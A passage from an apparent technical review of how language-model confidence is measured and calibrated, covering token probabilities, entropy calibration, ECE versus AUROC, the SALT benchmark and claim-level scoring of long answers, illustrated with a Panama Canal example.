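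The 72 business tasks in *Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) often hide a document that the user has no permission to see, such as a memo on an uninsured liability that should stop a deal. The benchmark separately scores whether the answer is correct, whether the system recognises that its evidence is incomplete, and how well it describes the gap. The main measure is how often an incomplete answer looks complete. Mohammadi's rules allow a model to skip an uncovered part of the question without comment, but Tallam's count this as a failure. For long answers the stricter rule seems better, because readers can easily miss a gap that the answer doesn't mention.

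Suppose an answer about the canal should contain eight facts, and the supplied documents support six. The answer covers five of those six, says that the documents don't explain how the United States obtained the land, and invents an account of how engineers controlled disease. Plain recall would be 5/8, or 6/8 if a lenient judge accepted the invented account. Under separate scoring for supported and unsupported facts, the answer covers 5/6 of the supported facts, discloses one of the two gaps, and fills the other with an unsupported claim.

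## Calibration on tasks with exact answer keys

A model that invents an account of how engineers controlled disease in Panama would do less harm if it reported low confidence in that account. To test whether models do this, researchers need to know which parts of an answer are right, but judges of open-ended answers make mistakes. Some researchers therefore study confidence on tasks with exact answer keys, such as arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and matrix multiplication.

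### What a token's probability measures

A language model generates one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, so the probability of the selected token is a confidence signal that requires no extra computation.

The probability a model assigns to a continuation measures how likely the wording is, not how likely the claim is to be true. After "The Panama Canal opened in", a model might give "August" a probability of 0.5 and "1914" a probability of 0.4. Both continuations are true, so the 0.4 does not mean that "1914" has a 60% chance of being wrong.

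A false sentence can also contain very likely tokens. Once a model has written "Colombia ratified", the words "the treaty" are very likely to follow, even if Colombia did not ratify it. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) point out in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* that the tokens of a final answer in mathematics can likewise be highly likely given the reasoning before them, even if that reasoning is wrong.

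### Combining the tokens in a span

A claim usually takes several tokens, so an evaluator has to combine their probabilities. Suppose a claim's three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3.

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Mean | (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3) ÷ 3 | 0.70 |
| Length-normalised product | cube root of the product | 0.62 |
| Perplexity | 1 ÷ length-normalised product | 1.60 |

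The product of the token probabilities is the model's probability for a claim's exact wording. It shrinks with every token, so a long claim gets a low score even if each token has a high probability. A hundred tokens with a probability of 0.98 each have a product of 0.13.

The length-normalised product corrects for answer length by taking the nth root of the product of n probabilities. Perplexity is its reciprocal, so a higher perplexity means less confidence. Perplexity is never below 1, so evaluators have to convert it to a scale from 0 to 1 before computing ECE.

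Averaging can hide one doubtful token. If a 20-token sentence has 19 tokens at probability 0.99 and a year at 0.2, the mean is 0.95 and the length-normalised product is 0.91, even though the year may be the only part a reader needs to check.

Ma and colleagues compared the average token probability over the whole response, including the reasoning, with the average over the final answer alone. They tested five open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of mathematics problems. The whole-response average had the lower ECE in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. Part of the reason is that, as small differences added up, the average tended to rise over a correct response and fall over an incorrect one.

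Some of the advantage is probably a coincidence, though. For Llama 3.1 8B, the mean probability over the whole response had an ECE of 0.053 on GSM8K, where the model solved 82% of the problems, and 0.457 on the harder GSMHard, where it solved 35%. These figures imply an average confidence of roughly 0.8 on both sets. A long response consists mostly of predictable words, so its mean probability is often about that high, which happened to be close to the model's accuracy on GSM8K.

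### Entropy calibration

Researchers can also check a model's probabilities against human writing, without checking whether the writing is true. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) measures a token's surprise as −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to it. A token with probability 1 has a surprise of 0, and less likely tokens have higher surprise.

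Log loss is the model's average surprise at text written by people, and entropy is its average surprise at text that it generates itself. A model is entropy calibrated if the two are equal:

average of −log p over the model's own text = average of −log p over human text

If entropy is too high, the generated text tends to become incoherent. If it is too low, the text tends to become repetitive.

Cao and colleagues tested four families of models with between 410 million and 72 billion parameters. These were mainly base models, which are trained to predict text but not further trained to act as chatbots. Each model continued 5,000 each of Wikipedia passages, stories and programming solutions for up to 1,024 tokens. Log loss on the human versions stayed flat or fell slightly from beginning to end, but the entropy of the models' own text kept rising.

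The usual explanation is that errors accumulate. During training, a model predicts the next token of human text. When it generates, it continues its own output, and each slightly odd choice makes the text less like its training data. Even a model that is very accurate at single steps can therefore drift. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) derives a worst-case bound with the same implication for long generations.

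Larger models drifted almost as much as smaller ones on prose. Cao and colleagues explain this with a simplified theory in which a model derails when it generates a token that it saw only once in training. The chance of this is proportional to

m^(1/α − 1)

where m is the number of training tokens and α describes how quickly frequencies fall from common tokens to rare ones. In prose α is about 1, so the exponent is about 0 and more data hardly helps. In code α is about 1.5, which gives an exponent of −1/3.

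The measured exponents were similar, at around −0.05 for the two prose datasets and −0.3 for code. Even with an exponent of −0.10, cutting the calibration error to a tenth would take ten billion times as much data. The researchers acknowledge that three datasets aren't enough to confirm the theory.

Chatbots can still write long, coherent answers because their developers reduce entropy in other ways. Instruction tuning, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, lowers entropy, and so does sampling only the more likely tokens. Both raise log loss, so the model covers less of the variety in human writing. The largest instruction-tuned models had too little entropy. Cao and colleagues prove that a model could in principle become calibrated without raising log loss, but their procedure is impractical.

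Entropy calibration does not involve checking answers against a key, so a perfectly entropy-calibrated model could still write, in typical, fluent prose, that Colombia ratified the treaty when it had not.

### Confidence in a single letter

Instruction tuning also changes how confident models are in their answers. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) studied this with up to 20 open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, including versions of Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and gpt-oss. The models gave single-letter answers to about 25,000 multiple-choice questions from four datasets, and the probability a model assigned to its letter served as its confidence.

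In most model families, the base model was better calibrated than the instruction-tuned one. Many instruction-tuned models put nearly all the probability on one letter, whether or not it was right, a pattern Müller and colleagues call polarization. Mistral's models were an exception.

Models trained to reason before answering differed by developer. OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early in their reasoning and gave extreme final probabilities. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 considered several options at greater length, and their probabilities were more spread out and better calibrated. The researchers suspect that training methods explain the difference, but the developers haven't published enough detail to check.

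### When ECE only measures the error rate

If a model gives every answer a confidence of almost 1, its ECE is almost exactly the share of answers it gets wrong. Ma and colleagues' results for two Qwen3 models show this, with confidence measured as the mean probability of the final answer's tokens.

| Model | Dataset | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | SVAMP | 0.972 | 0.028 |
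| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | GSM8K | 0.958 | 0.042 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | GSMHard | 0.810 | 0.190 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | SVAMP | 0.943 | 0.057 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | GSM8K | 0.938 | 0.062 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | GSMHard | 0.701 | 0.298 |

Accuracy and ECE add up to 1 in every row, apart from a rounding difference in the last. The ECE of 0.028 is low because the questions were easy. The model was just as confident on the harder problems, where it was wrong 19% of the time.

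Müller and colleagues therefore plot confidence against accuracy instead of relying on ECE alone. Their claim that a polarized model has lost any signal that could separate right answers from wrong ones may be too strong, because confidences of 0.9999 and 0.998 look the same on a plot but could still rank right answers above wrong ones. AUROC would detect this. The paper includes AUROC figures but doesn't use them to judge the methods.

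### Four ways to score a whole response

For their second experiment, Müller and colleagues collected 685,000 responses from 12 instruction-tuned and reasoning models. They took 250 questions from each of seven science and mathematics datasets (ARC supplied both an easy and a hard set). Each model wrote ten responses to every prompt. On multiple-choice questions, the models judged each of the four options correct or incorrect in a separate prompt.

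Average response length ranged from 286 tokens on SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems, to 2,403 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The researchers applied all four methods to the same responses, so no method was tested on easier text than the others.

| Method | Source of the confidence | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized uncertainty | The model states how likely its answer is to be correct | A few high values, with little relation to accuracy |
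| P(True) | The model judges whether its answer is true, and the evaluator reads the probability of that label | Near 1 for many models |
| Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) | For each token, a second model checks whether likely alternatives would change the meaning; the evaluator multiplies the results | Near 0 for long responses |
| Answer consistency | The share of the ten responses that reach the same final answer | Rises with accuracy |

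P(True) depends on the probability of a single label, so polarization affects it directly. With the two small Llama models that Ma and colleagues tested, P(True) still had a lower ECE than the answer tokens on all three datasets.

CCP failed largely because it multiplies the confidences of all the tokens in a response. A thousand tokens with a confidence of 0.99 each give a product of about 0.00004. CCP was designed for single claims, and Müller and colleagues extended it to whole responses, so its failure here is weak evidence against using it on single claims.

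Answer consistency sets a response's confidence to the share of responses that reach the same final answer. If seven of ten responses to a physics problem end with the same number, each of those seven gets a confidence of 0.7. The method is calibrated if about 70% of responses with that confidence are right. In the plots, accuracy was close to confidence across models and datasets.

Müller and colleagues suggest a reason, although they did not test it. The other methods draw on a single derivation, and a model can be confident at every step of a wrong one. Repeated sampling shows whether different derivations lead to the same answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) had earlier found something similar on short answers. It reports that base models are well calibrated on the meaning of their answers even though they learn by predicting tokens, and attributes this to a theoretical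 link between calibration and low prediction error.

The comparison probably makes answer consistency look somewhat better than it is. The paper's main summary measure is the correlation between confidence and accuracy across groups of responses. This correlation can be perfect even if every confidence is 20 points too high, and a group with five responses counts as much as one with 5,000. The multiple-choice format also favors consistency. Three of the four options are wrong, so a model that rejected every option every time would be perfectly consistent and right 75% of the time. But the arithmetic problems don't have this flaw, and consistency tracked accuracy there too.

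Consistency fails as a measure of confidence when a model repeats the same mistake. If all ten responses contain the false claim that Colombia ratified the treaty, that claim gets a confidence of 1. Consistency can also mislead when a question has several valid readings, or when the evaluator treats different answers as the same. Generating ten responses also takes ten times as much compute as generating one.

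The experiment grades only the final answer. A 2,000-token response counts as correct if it ends with the right number, even if two errors in the reasoning cancelled out. The results therefore can't show whether a model can identify which part of a long answer is wrong.

### An answer key with many parts

Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, built a benchmark called SALT to fill this gap. They presented it at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. A program generates each problem and computes its only correct output, which has many parts. The main analysis covers six tasks:

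- multiplying two matrices
- computing a Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of another
- predicting what a Python function returns
- deducing which variables are true from a set of logical formulas
- writing the complement of a DNA sequence, by swapping A with T and C with G
- listing all the words of one kind in a passage, such as colours, in order

The smallest part that SALT scores is a unit, such as one matrix entry or one word. A unit is correct only if it exactly matches the unit at the same position in the answer key. A line is a group of units, such as a row of a matrix. The test set has 1,748 problems and almost 55,000 units.

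The researchers tested more than 50 models, ranging from one with 500 million parameters to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. The tasks are harder than they look. Average precision was 68.0% on the Python task but only 37.8% on the DNA task, even though its rule fits in one sentence.

Confidence computed from token probabilities was better calibrated than confidence the models stated in words, and it also ranked units better. The product of the token probabilities gave the best ranking. Several formulas were about equally well calibrated, with the highest single token probability slightly ahead.

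### Pooled and within-answer ranking

Pooled ranking computes AUROC over the units from all answers together. Within-answer ranking compares only units from the same answer.

Suppose a model writes two answers with five claims each. In an answer about the Panama Canal, four claims are right, and each claim has a confidence of 0.9. In an answer about a much less famous canal, one claim is right, and each claim has a confidence of 0.5.

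Pooling gives five correct and five incorrect claims, which makes 25 pairs. The correct claim has higher confidence in 16 pairs and lower confidence in one, and the other eight are ties. Each tie counts as half, so the pooled AUROC is (16 + 4) ÷ 25 = 0.80. Within either answer, every pair is a tie, so the within-answer AUROC is 0.5.

The pooled figure is meaningful because the model is less confident about the topic it knows less well. But the model's confidence doesn't help someone reading only the answer about the Panama Canal find the false claim. Within-answer ranking is the better measure for that reader, while pooled ranking suits a company deciding which answers to send to a human reviewer.

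For individual units, many models in SALT had a within-answer AUROC between about 0.45 and 0.7. Some were no better than guessing, and the confidence scores for correct and incorrect units overlapped heavily.

Whole lines were easier to rank than single units, and the difference was highly statistically significant. However, Amit and colleagues measured it with pooled AUROC, which shows that a model's confidence can separate good lines from bad ones across many problems, but not necessarily that it can find the bad line in a particular matrix. The difference was small for DNA and much larger for listing words, and the researchers don't claim to have a full explanation.

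### Corrupting and repairing earlier output

Later units in an output were wrong more often than earlier ones, and outputs with more early errors had more late ones. When 15% of the units so far were wrong, later units were right only about half the time. This doesn't prove early errors cause later ones, since a hard problem could produce both.

Amit and colleagues tested the cause directly on the DNA task. They took a model's own partial output, replaced some correct units with wrong ones or some wrong units with correct ones, and had the model write the next unit again. DNA suits this experiment because each correct base depends only on the input, so changing one base in the output doesn't change what the others should be.

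Repairing earlier units made the next unit an average of 12 percentage points more likely to be correct, and corrupting them made it 23 points less likely. When the researchers separated the effects of errors anywhere in the earlier output from those of errors in the last ten units, the former mattered about twice as much. The inserted errors were random, so a model's natural mistakes may have different effects.

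Accuracy also fell as the output grew longer. Amit and colleagues call this effect bounded because 95% of the decline occurred within the first 67 units, but it was still large. According to their fitted curves, a model that had made no errors so far had a 92% chance of getting the next unit right near the beginning, but only about 23% at the longest lengths, which is roughly what guessing among the four possible bases would achieve. A likely reason is that models lose their place in the input. The researchers didn't vary length experimentally, so this part of their analysis is less certain.

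The causes may be different in ordinary prose. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* attributes most of the decline in longer answers to models running out of learned facts, which can't happen when the prompt contains the entire DNA sequence. But the experiment shows that earlier errors can cause later ones even when the later units don't logically depend on the earlier ones. In an account of the canal, later claims often do depend on earlier ones. For example, once an answer has incorrectly said that Colombia ratified the treaty, there is little reason for it to mention the warships.

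### Better accuracy with worse ranking

Amit and colleagues compared reasoning models with instruction-tuned models of the same architecture and size. They also compared the same model with and without a prompt to work step by step. Both kinds of reasoning improved accuracy but made confidence less reliable for ranking correct output above incorrect output.

The main text reports that, compared with the model without reasoning, precision rose by 78.2% and ECE improved by 60.8%, while AUROC fell by 23.3%. An appendix gives smaller median changes for reasoning models, with ECE about 16% lower and AUROC about 5% lower. When a step-by-step prompt was added to these models, the drop in AUROC was about 11.6%. The direction is the same throughout, but the size of the effect is unclear.

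The improvement in ECE came from better accuracy. Once the researchers accounted for precision, reasoning had no significant effect on ECE. Similarly, Wang, Luo and colleagues lowered a model's ECE through training without improving its AUROC.

The loss in ranking may be partly due to SALT computing confidence only from the tokens of the final output. A reasoning model may work out a matrix entry with some uncertainty and then copy it into the output, which makes the copied tokens very likely whether or not the entry is right. Ma and colleagues' finding that the whole response carried more information than the final answer fits this explanation. A fair test would compute confidence from the reasoning as well.

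### Recalibration that lowers ECE and harms ranking

SALT compares three ways to recalibrate a model's confidences with labelled examples. Two stretch or shift the scores onto a scale from 0 to 1. The third, binned recalibration, sorts the scores into intervals and replaces each score with the share of labelled examples in its interval that were correct.

Binned recalibration gave the lowest ECE, but it also lowered AUROC. Suppose two wrong units have confidences of 0.91 and 0.93, and two correct ones have 0.95 and 0.97. AUROC is 1, but the average confidence of 0.94 is far above the accuracy of 0.5. If all four fall into the same bin, each gets a new confidence of 0.5. The calibration error disappears, and AUROC drops to 0.5 because every pair is tied.

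Binning creates ties and can even reverse the order of two intervals, whereas a strictly increasing adjustment preserves the ranking. A simple remedy is to keep both scores, using the original to decide what to check first and the recalibrated one to show readers how likely a claim is to be right. Amit and colleagues report each measure under the recalibration method that suits it best, so their best ECE and best AUROC may come from different sets of confidences.

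Recalibration matters more towards the end of an output. Without it, the ECE of the mean token probability rose from about 0.2 near the beginning to more than 0.5 near the end. Models made more errors as they went on, but their confidence didn't fall enough to match.

A mapping learned on one kind of question may not suit another. Ma and colleagues learned one for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, and it lowered ECE on the harder GSMHard by 0.209. But a mapping learned on GSMHard raised ECE on GSM8K by 0.189, presumably because it set the model's confidence too low on problems it could solve. So for open questions, a mapping fitted to famous canals could be badly wrong for obscure ones.

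### One omission counted as three errors

SALT compares outputs with the key position by position, which causes trouble when a model leaves something out. Take the key A B C D E and the output A C D E:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | A | B | C | D | E |
| Output | A | C | D | E | |
| Match | yes | no | no | no | |

Precision is one out of four. The model's only mistake was leaving out B, but this moved every later unit one place to the left, so SALT counts three errors.

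Realignment fixes this by allowing gaps. The Needleman–Wunsch algorithm, which biologists use to compare genetic sequences, finds the alignment with the most matches while keeping the units in order. Here it puts a gap where B should be, and A, C, D and E all match. Precision becomes four out of four and recall four out of five, which is correct for an output that omits one unit and adds no false ones.

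Position scoring also distorts calibration. Suppose the model gave A, D and E a confidence of 0.9 and C a confidence of 0.5, for an average of 0.8. Scored by position, its accuracy is 0.25, so it looks badly overconfident. After realignment, its accuracy is 1, so it looks slightly underconfident. The actual mistake was omitting B, and no confidence score reflects it because the model only gave confidences to the items it wrote.

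In an appendix, Amit and colleagues report that realignment raised precision on all the tasks, especially the logic task. They kept position scoring for their main results. Their best reason is that position is part of the answer in some tasks, since a correct number in the wrong row of a matrix is wrong.

They also argue that realignment can lower precision artificially, but their example doesn't support this. For the key 1 1 1 1 3 and the output 1 3, they give a precision of 50% by position and 40% after realignment. The paper defines precision as the number of matching units divided by the number generated. Both generated units match after realignment, so precision should be 100%. Recall is 40%, as they state.

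Shifted positions could explain much of the poor performance on DNA. The sequences average about 97 bases. If a model skipped the 20th base and made no other mistake, the first 19 would match, and about a quarter of the remaining 77 would match by chance. Its precision would be about 40%, close to the average of 37.8%. This doesn't show that models made this mistake, but it would be easy to check.

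The shifts may also explain some of the weak within-answer ranking, because scoring by position marks many units wrong even though high confidence in them was justified. The appendix reports how realignment affects precision, but it doesn't report AUROC after realignment. Until someone computes that, the AUROC range of 0.45 to 0.7 is better evidence about SALT's strict scoring than about whether models can detect their own errors.

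### How far these tasks resemble open questions

Exact answer keys avoid unreliable grading, which can distort calibration results on free text. They also remove much of what makes an open question difficult. A SALT problem specifies everything the output must contain, so a model never has to decide which facts matter. Precision and recall had an average correlation of 0.98 across SALT's tasks, but they often diverge in open answers.

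Exact-answer tasks and prose also differ in how many ways a correct answer can be worded. A matrix entry of 135 has essentially one correct form, so a low token probability usually means the model is uncertain about the number. A model can state Colombia's rejection of the treaty in dozens of ways, and each has a low probability even if the model is certain of the fact. Token probabilities should therefore be a less reliable measure of confidence in prose. On the other hand, a model may show clearer signs of uncertainty when it hasn't learned a date than when it loses its place in a long sequence, which is a rather mechanical error.

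Results don't transfer perfectly even between tasks with answer keys. Amit and colleagues checked whether the confidence formulas that did best on SALT also did best elsewhere. When they scored SALT line by line, the rank correlations with AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, were 0.68 for AUROC and 0.74 for ECE. Agreement with MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, was weak. History questions differ from matrix multiplication more than either of these tests does, so the results may transfer to them even less well.

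Answer consistency is hard to measure for a different reason, which is that ten accounts of the Panama Canal have no single final answer to compare. An evaluator could take one claim, such as Colombia's rejection of the treaty, and count how many of the other nine accounts agree with it. But some accounts may not mention Colombia, and the evaluator would have to decide whether to count those accounts as disagreeing.

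## Calibration claim by claim in free text

Free text has no answer key, so researchers who test calibration on it have to build one for each answer. They split the answer into sentences or claims and check each one, as they would to measure factual precision, but they also give each one a confidence score. They can then compute ECE and AUROC as they would for any other set of items, but the results depend on where the confidence scores came from and how often the checker is wrong.

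### Sources of confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is in each claim. For example, an evaluator shows it the claim "George Goethals was chief engineer from 1907" and asks for a rating from 0 to 10. A reply of 9 becomes a confidence of 0.9.

An evaluator can also ask the model whether the claim is true or false and use the probability it gives to the word "True" as its confidence. If "True" gets 0.7 and "False" gets 0.2, the confidence is 0.7, or 0.78 if the evaluator counts only those two words.

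Agreement between answers takes more work. The model answers the same question again, say ten times, and a second model checks whether each new answer supports the claim. Suppose the claim is that Colombia ratified the treaty. Four of the ten new accounts support it, one contradicts it, and five don't mention Colombia. The confidence depends on what the evaluator does with those five:

| Treatment of accounts that don't mention the claim | Calculation | Confidence |
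|---|---|---|
| Count them as lacking support | 4 ÷ 10 | 0.40 |
| Leave them out | 4 ÷ (4 + 1) | 0.80 |
| Count them as not contradicting | 9 ÷ 10 | 0.90 |

Automatic versions often use an entailment model, which gives the probability that a text supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues average the probability of support over the sampled answers and call this claim-response entailment. LUQ, a 2024 method, divides the probability of support by the combined probability of support and contradiction before averaging. For an account that doesn't mention Colombia, the entailment model might give 0.06 for support, 0.02 for contradiction and 0.92 for neither. That account contributes 0.06 to claim-response entailment but 0.75 to LUQ, even though it contains almost no evidence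 about the claim.

### Atomic calibration

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared five of these signals on seven Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The three datasets were biographies of 500 people, 1,140 LongFact questions and WildHallu, which covers 7,917 people and things that users had mentioned to chatbots. GPT-4o split the answers into claims and checked them against Wikipedia and Google results. Each model wrote 20 more answers for the agreement signals.

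They also gave each whole answer a confidence, which was the average over its claims, and compared it with the share of those claims that were true. These are the results for Mistral 7B on two of the datasets:

| Source of confidence | Biographies: ECE, claims | ECE, answers | AUROC, claims | LongFact: ECE, claims | ECE, answers | AUROC, claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, silence counted as lack of support | 0.137 | 0.085 | 0.819 | 0.084 | 0.025 | 0.801 |
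| Agreement, silent answers left out | 0.422 | 0.387 | 0.650 | 0.134 | 0.119 | 0.617 |
| Probability of "True", claim alone | 0.302 | 0.160 | 0.752 | 0.204 | 0.088 | 0.666 |
| Probability of "True", with the topic | 0.248 | 0.083 | 0.775 | 0.157 | 0.041 | 0.753 |
| Rating from 0 to 10 | 0.445 | 0.414 | 0.650 | 0.100 | 0.044 | 0.679 |

Treating answers that didn't mention a claim as not supporting it gave much better results than leaving those answers out. Across all seven models, the method that counted them had an ECE of 0.06 to 0.14 and an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.84. Bouchard and colleagues likewise found that claim-response entailment ranked claims better than LUQ's formula did.

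A likely reason is that nothing contradicts an invented detail. If a model makes up a bridge collapse during the building of the canal, its other accounts probably just won't mention one. But true facts that models rarely mention also get low confidence. If only two of ten accounts cover William Gorgas's sanitary work, a correct claim about it gets a confidence of 0.2.

*SpanUQ* (2026) describes a method that learns to predict how often sampled answers contradict a passage, counting only the samples that support or contradict it. Like the weaker agreement signal, this target ignores samples that don't address the passage, so it may miss many invented details.

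Qwen2 7B's ratings on LongFact are another example of a low ECE with weak ranking. Their ECE was 0.035, but their AUROC was 0.63.

### What an average hides

The published figures for the three smallest models allow 45 comparisons of ECE between individual claims and whole answers. ECE was lower for whole answers in 41 of them, and in the other four the two values differed by less than 0.01. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models that look well calibrated on whole answers are poorly calibrated on individual claims.

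Much of this difference is arithmetic, as the short canal answer shows if it leaves out its remark about modern ships:

| Claim | Confidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A French attempt in the 1880s failed | 0.7 | true |
| The United States took over the project | 0.7 | true |
| Colombia ratified a treaty granting the United States the land | 0.9 | false |
| George Goethals was chief engineer from 1907 | 0.8 | true |
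| The canal opened in August 1914 | 0.9 | true |

The average confidence is 0.8 and four of the five claims are true, so the answer as a whole looks perfectly calibrated. But when the claims are grouped by confidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3 for the two claims at 0.7, 0.2 for the one at 0.8 and 0.4 for the two at 0.9. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the claims gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.32. The average also hides that the false claim, about Colombia, is tied for the highest confidence in the answer.

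Averaging cancels errors only if they go in different directions. For Mistral 7B's biographies, the probability of "True" with the topic given had an ECE of 0.25 for claims and 0.08 for answers, so it was probably too high for some claims and too low for others. The ratings had ECEs of 0.45 and 0.41, which suggests they were nearly always too high.

An evaluator who wants to know how far to trust a model's answers overall can reasonably use the average confidence, but a reader who wants to find the false statement about Colombia needs the confidence for each claim.

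### Answers that are partly right

Earlier researchers tried to calibrate confidence in long answers without splitting them into claims. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models*, pointed out that "70% confident" is ambiguous when an answer can be partly right. It could mean a 70% chance that the whole answer is correct, or certainty that 70% of the answer is correct.

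They therefore spread the model's confidence over a range of scores. For a canal answer graded from 0 to 5, a model might give a probability of 0.2 to a score of 3, 0.5 to 4 and 0.3 to 5. The model is calibrated if half of the answers it gives a 0.5 probability of scoring 4 do score 4, and the same holds for every other score and probability. Their measure, ECE-M, computes a calibration error for each score and weights it by how often answers get that score.

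The probabilities came either from having the model grade its own answer several times or from comparing the answer with other sampled answers. On average across five models, including Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, comparison worked better on ASQA, the set of ambiguous factual questions. Its ECE-M was 0.18, against 0.29 for self-grading, and its average predicted score correlated at 0.47 with the actual score, against 0.16. On open-ended Reddit questions, comparison had the lower ECE-M, but self-grading had a slightly higher correlation.

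ECE-M can make a useless confidence signal look good. One baseline put almost all its confidence on a score of 0 whatever the answer, yet its ECE-M on ASQA was 0.28, slightly better than self-grading. If answers score evenly across the five levels from 1 to 5, such a baseline is wrong by only 0.2 at each level, so its ECE-M is 0.2. On news summaries its ECE-M was 0.77, presumably because GPT-4 gave most summaries the same score. Huang and colleagues recommend using several measures together, which helps here because the baseline's correlation on ASQA was near zero.

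A range of scores can cover qualities of the whole answer, such as completeness, that claim-by-claim confidences leave out, but it can't show which claim is wrong.

### Combining self-assessment with agreement

Zhang and colleagues divide the signals into two families. Discriminative methods have the model judge a claim, through a rating or the probability of "True". Generative methods measure agreement among sampled answers. Combining two signals from the same family helped little because they tended to rank claims similarly, whereas signals from different families seem to catch different errors.

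For Llama 3 8B on WildHallu, agreement had an AUROC of 0.820 and the ratings had 0.798, while a weighted average of the two reached 0.870. The average also had the lowest ECE, at 0.051, compared with 0.053 for the ratings and 0.111 for agreement.

The researchers also proposed lowering the confidence when the two signals disagree. One of their formulas changes the weights according to the size of the disagreement, which works out to:

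combined confidence = weighted average − γ × (difference between the signals)²

Here γ is a small constant such as 0.1. With that value, if a claim scores 0.9 on agreement and 0.3 on the model's rating, the equally weighted average is 0.6 and the adjusted confidence is 0.564.

On WildHallu, this raised Llama 3 8B's AUROC further to 0.883. On biographies, it cut ECE to 0.041, from 0.109 for the weighted average. With γ at 0.1, the formula can't lower any confidence by more than 0.1, and it lowers most by far less, so the drop in ECE probably also reflects different weights or a larger γ chosen on the tuning data. For Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B, the plain weighted average was often just as good. The evidence for combining the two families is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular formula.

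Larger models assessed their own claims better, at least on biographies. The ECE of the ratings fell from 0.268 for Llama 3 8B to 0.106 for the 70B version, and from 0.415 to 0.114 between the smallest and largest Qwen2 models. Agreement hardly changed with size. These are all 2023 and 2024 models, so self-assessment may have improved since.

### How confidence changes through an answer

Zhang and colleagues also divided each answer's claims into five equal parts and compared the average confidence in each part. When the models judged their own claims, confidence fell over the course of the answer. Agreement between samples was lowest in the middle. The researchers suggest that models tend to open and close with general statements, such as saying that a person made a significant impact in their field, and repeat these in every sample. The specific facts in the middle vary more.

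The fall in confidence is at least in the right direction, because Min and colleagues found that biographies become less accurate towards the end. The rise in agreement at the end is harder to interpret. A closing remark that the canal was a great achievement may deserve high confidence, but it contains almost no information. An evaluator who averages agreement over the whole answer gives such remarks the same weight as the claim about Colombia's decision.

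### Simple and complicated scorers

By 2026 researchers had many ways to measure agreement but had mostly compared only a few at a time. Bouchard and colleagues at CVS Health organised these methods by three design choices: whether to split an answer into sentences or claims, how to score each piece, and how to combine the scores into one for the whole answer.

They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and Llama 4 Maverick on 500 biography prompts and 400 new questions about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Each model wrote one answer to be scored and ten more for comparison. Besides entailment, the main methods were:

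- **Matched sentences.** Split the sampled answers too, and compare each sentence with the most similar one in every sample.
- **Questions.** Turn each claim or sentence into a question, ask the model several times and measure whether its replies agree.
- **Networks.** Link every claim to the answers that support it, and give higher confidence to claims near the centre of the resulting network.

The table shows the range over the five models for one version of most of these methods, plus the confidence that the models stated when asked:

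| Method | Unit | AUROC, biographies | AUROC, science and geography | ECE, biographies | ECE, science and geography |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | claim | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 | 0.10–0.15 | 0.14–0.17 |
| Network (closeness) | claim | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.09–0.21 | 0.12–0.21 |
| Questions (replies don't contradict) | claim | 0.62–0.65 | 0.55–0.59 | 0.17–0.29 | 0.22–0.27 |
| Stated confidence | claim | 0.59–0.69 | 0.58–0.65 | 0.09–0.23 | 0.06–0.28 |
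| Entailment | sentence | 0.65–0.72 | 0.56–0.67 | 0.13–0.17 | 0.15–0.22 |
| Stated confidence | sentence | 0.56–0.67 | 0.53–0.64 | 0.28–0.48 | 0.26–0.49 |

Simple entailment had the best AUROC for claims in three of the ten combinations of model and dataset, and was within 0.01 of the best in the other seven. The network methods that sometimes beat it needed three times as many comparisons and about three times as many generated texts. Entailment also gained almost nothing from sampling more than five answers, so it needs even less compute.

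The question method did badly on claims because many don't translate into a question with a single right answer. "Katherine Ryan was an actor" becomes "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", but she is also a comedian, writer and presenter, so a model can give a different correct reply each time and look uncertain. The method worked better on sentences, because one sentence could list all her professions.

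Some network measures ranked claims fairly well but had an ECE above 0.6. PageRank, which scores a claim by how often a random walk through the network reaches it, gives every claim a score close to 0. If these scores are used as confidence and 72% of the claims are true, ECE is about 0.72. Recalibration could fix this mismatch.

Averaging the claim scores worked best overall for producing a single score for the whole answer. Using the lowest claim score instead reduced the correlation with the answer's accuracy by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. The lowest score would be more useful, though, for finding one false claim about Colombia, provided the signal ranks that claim low.

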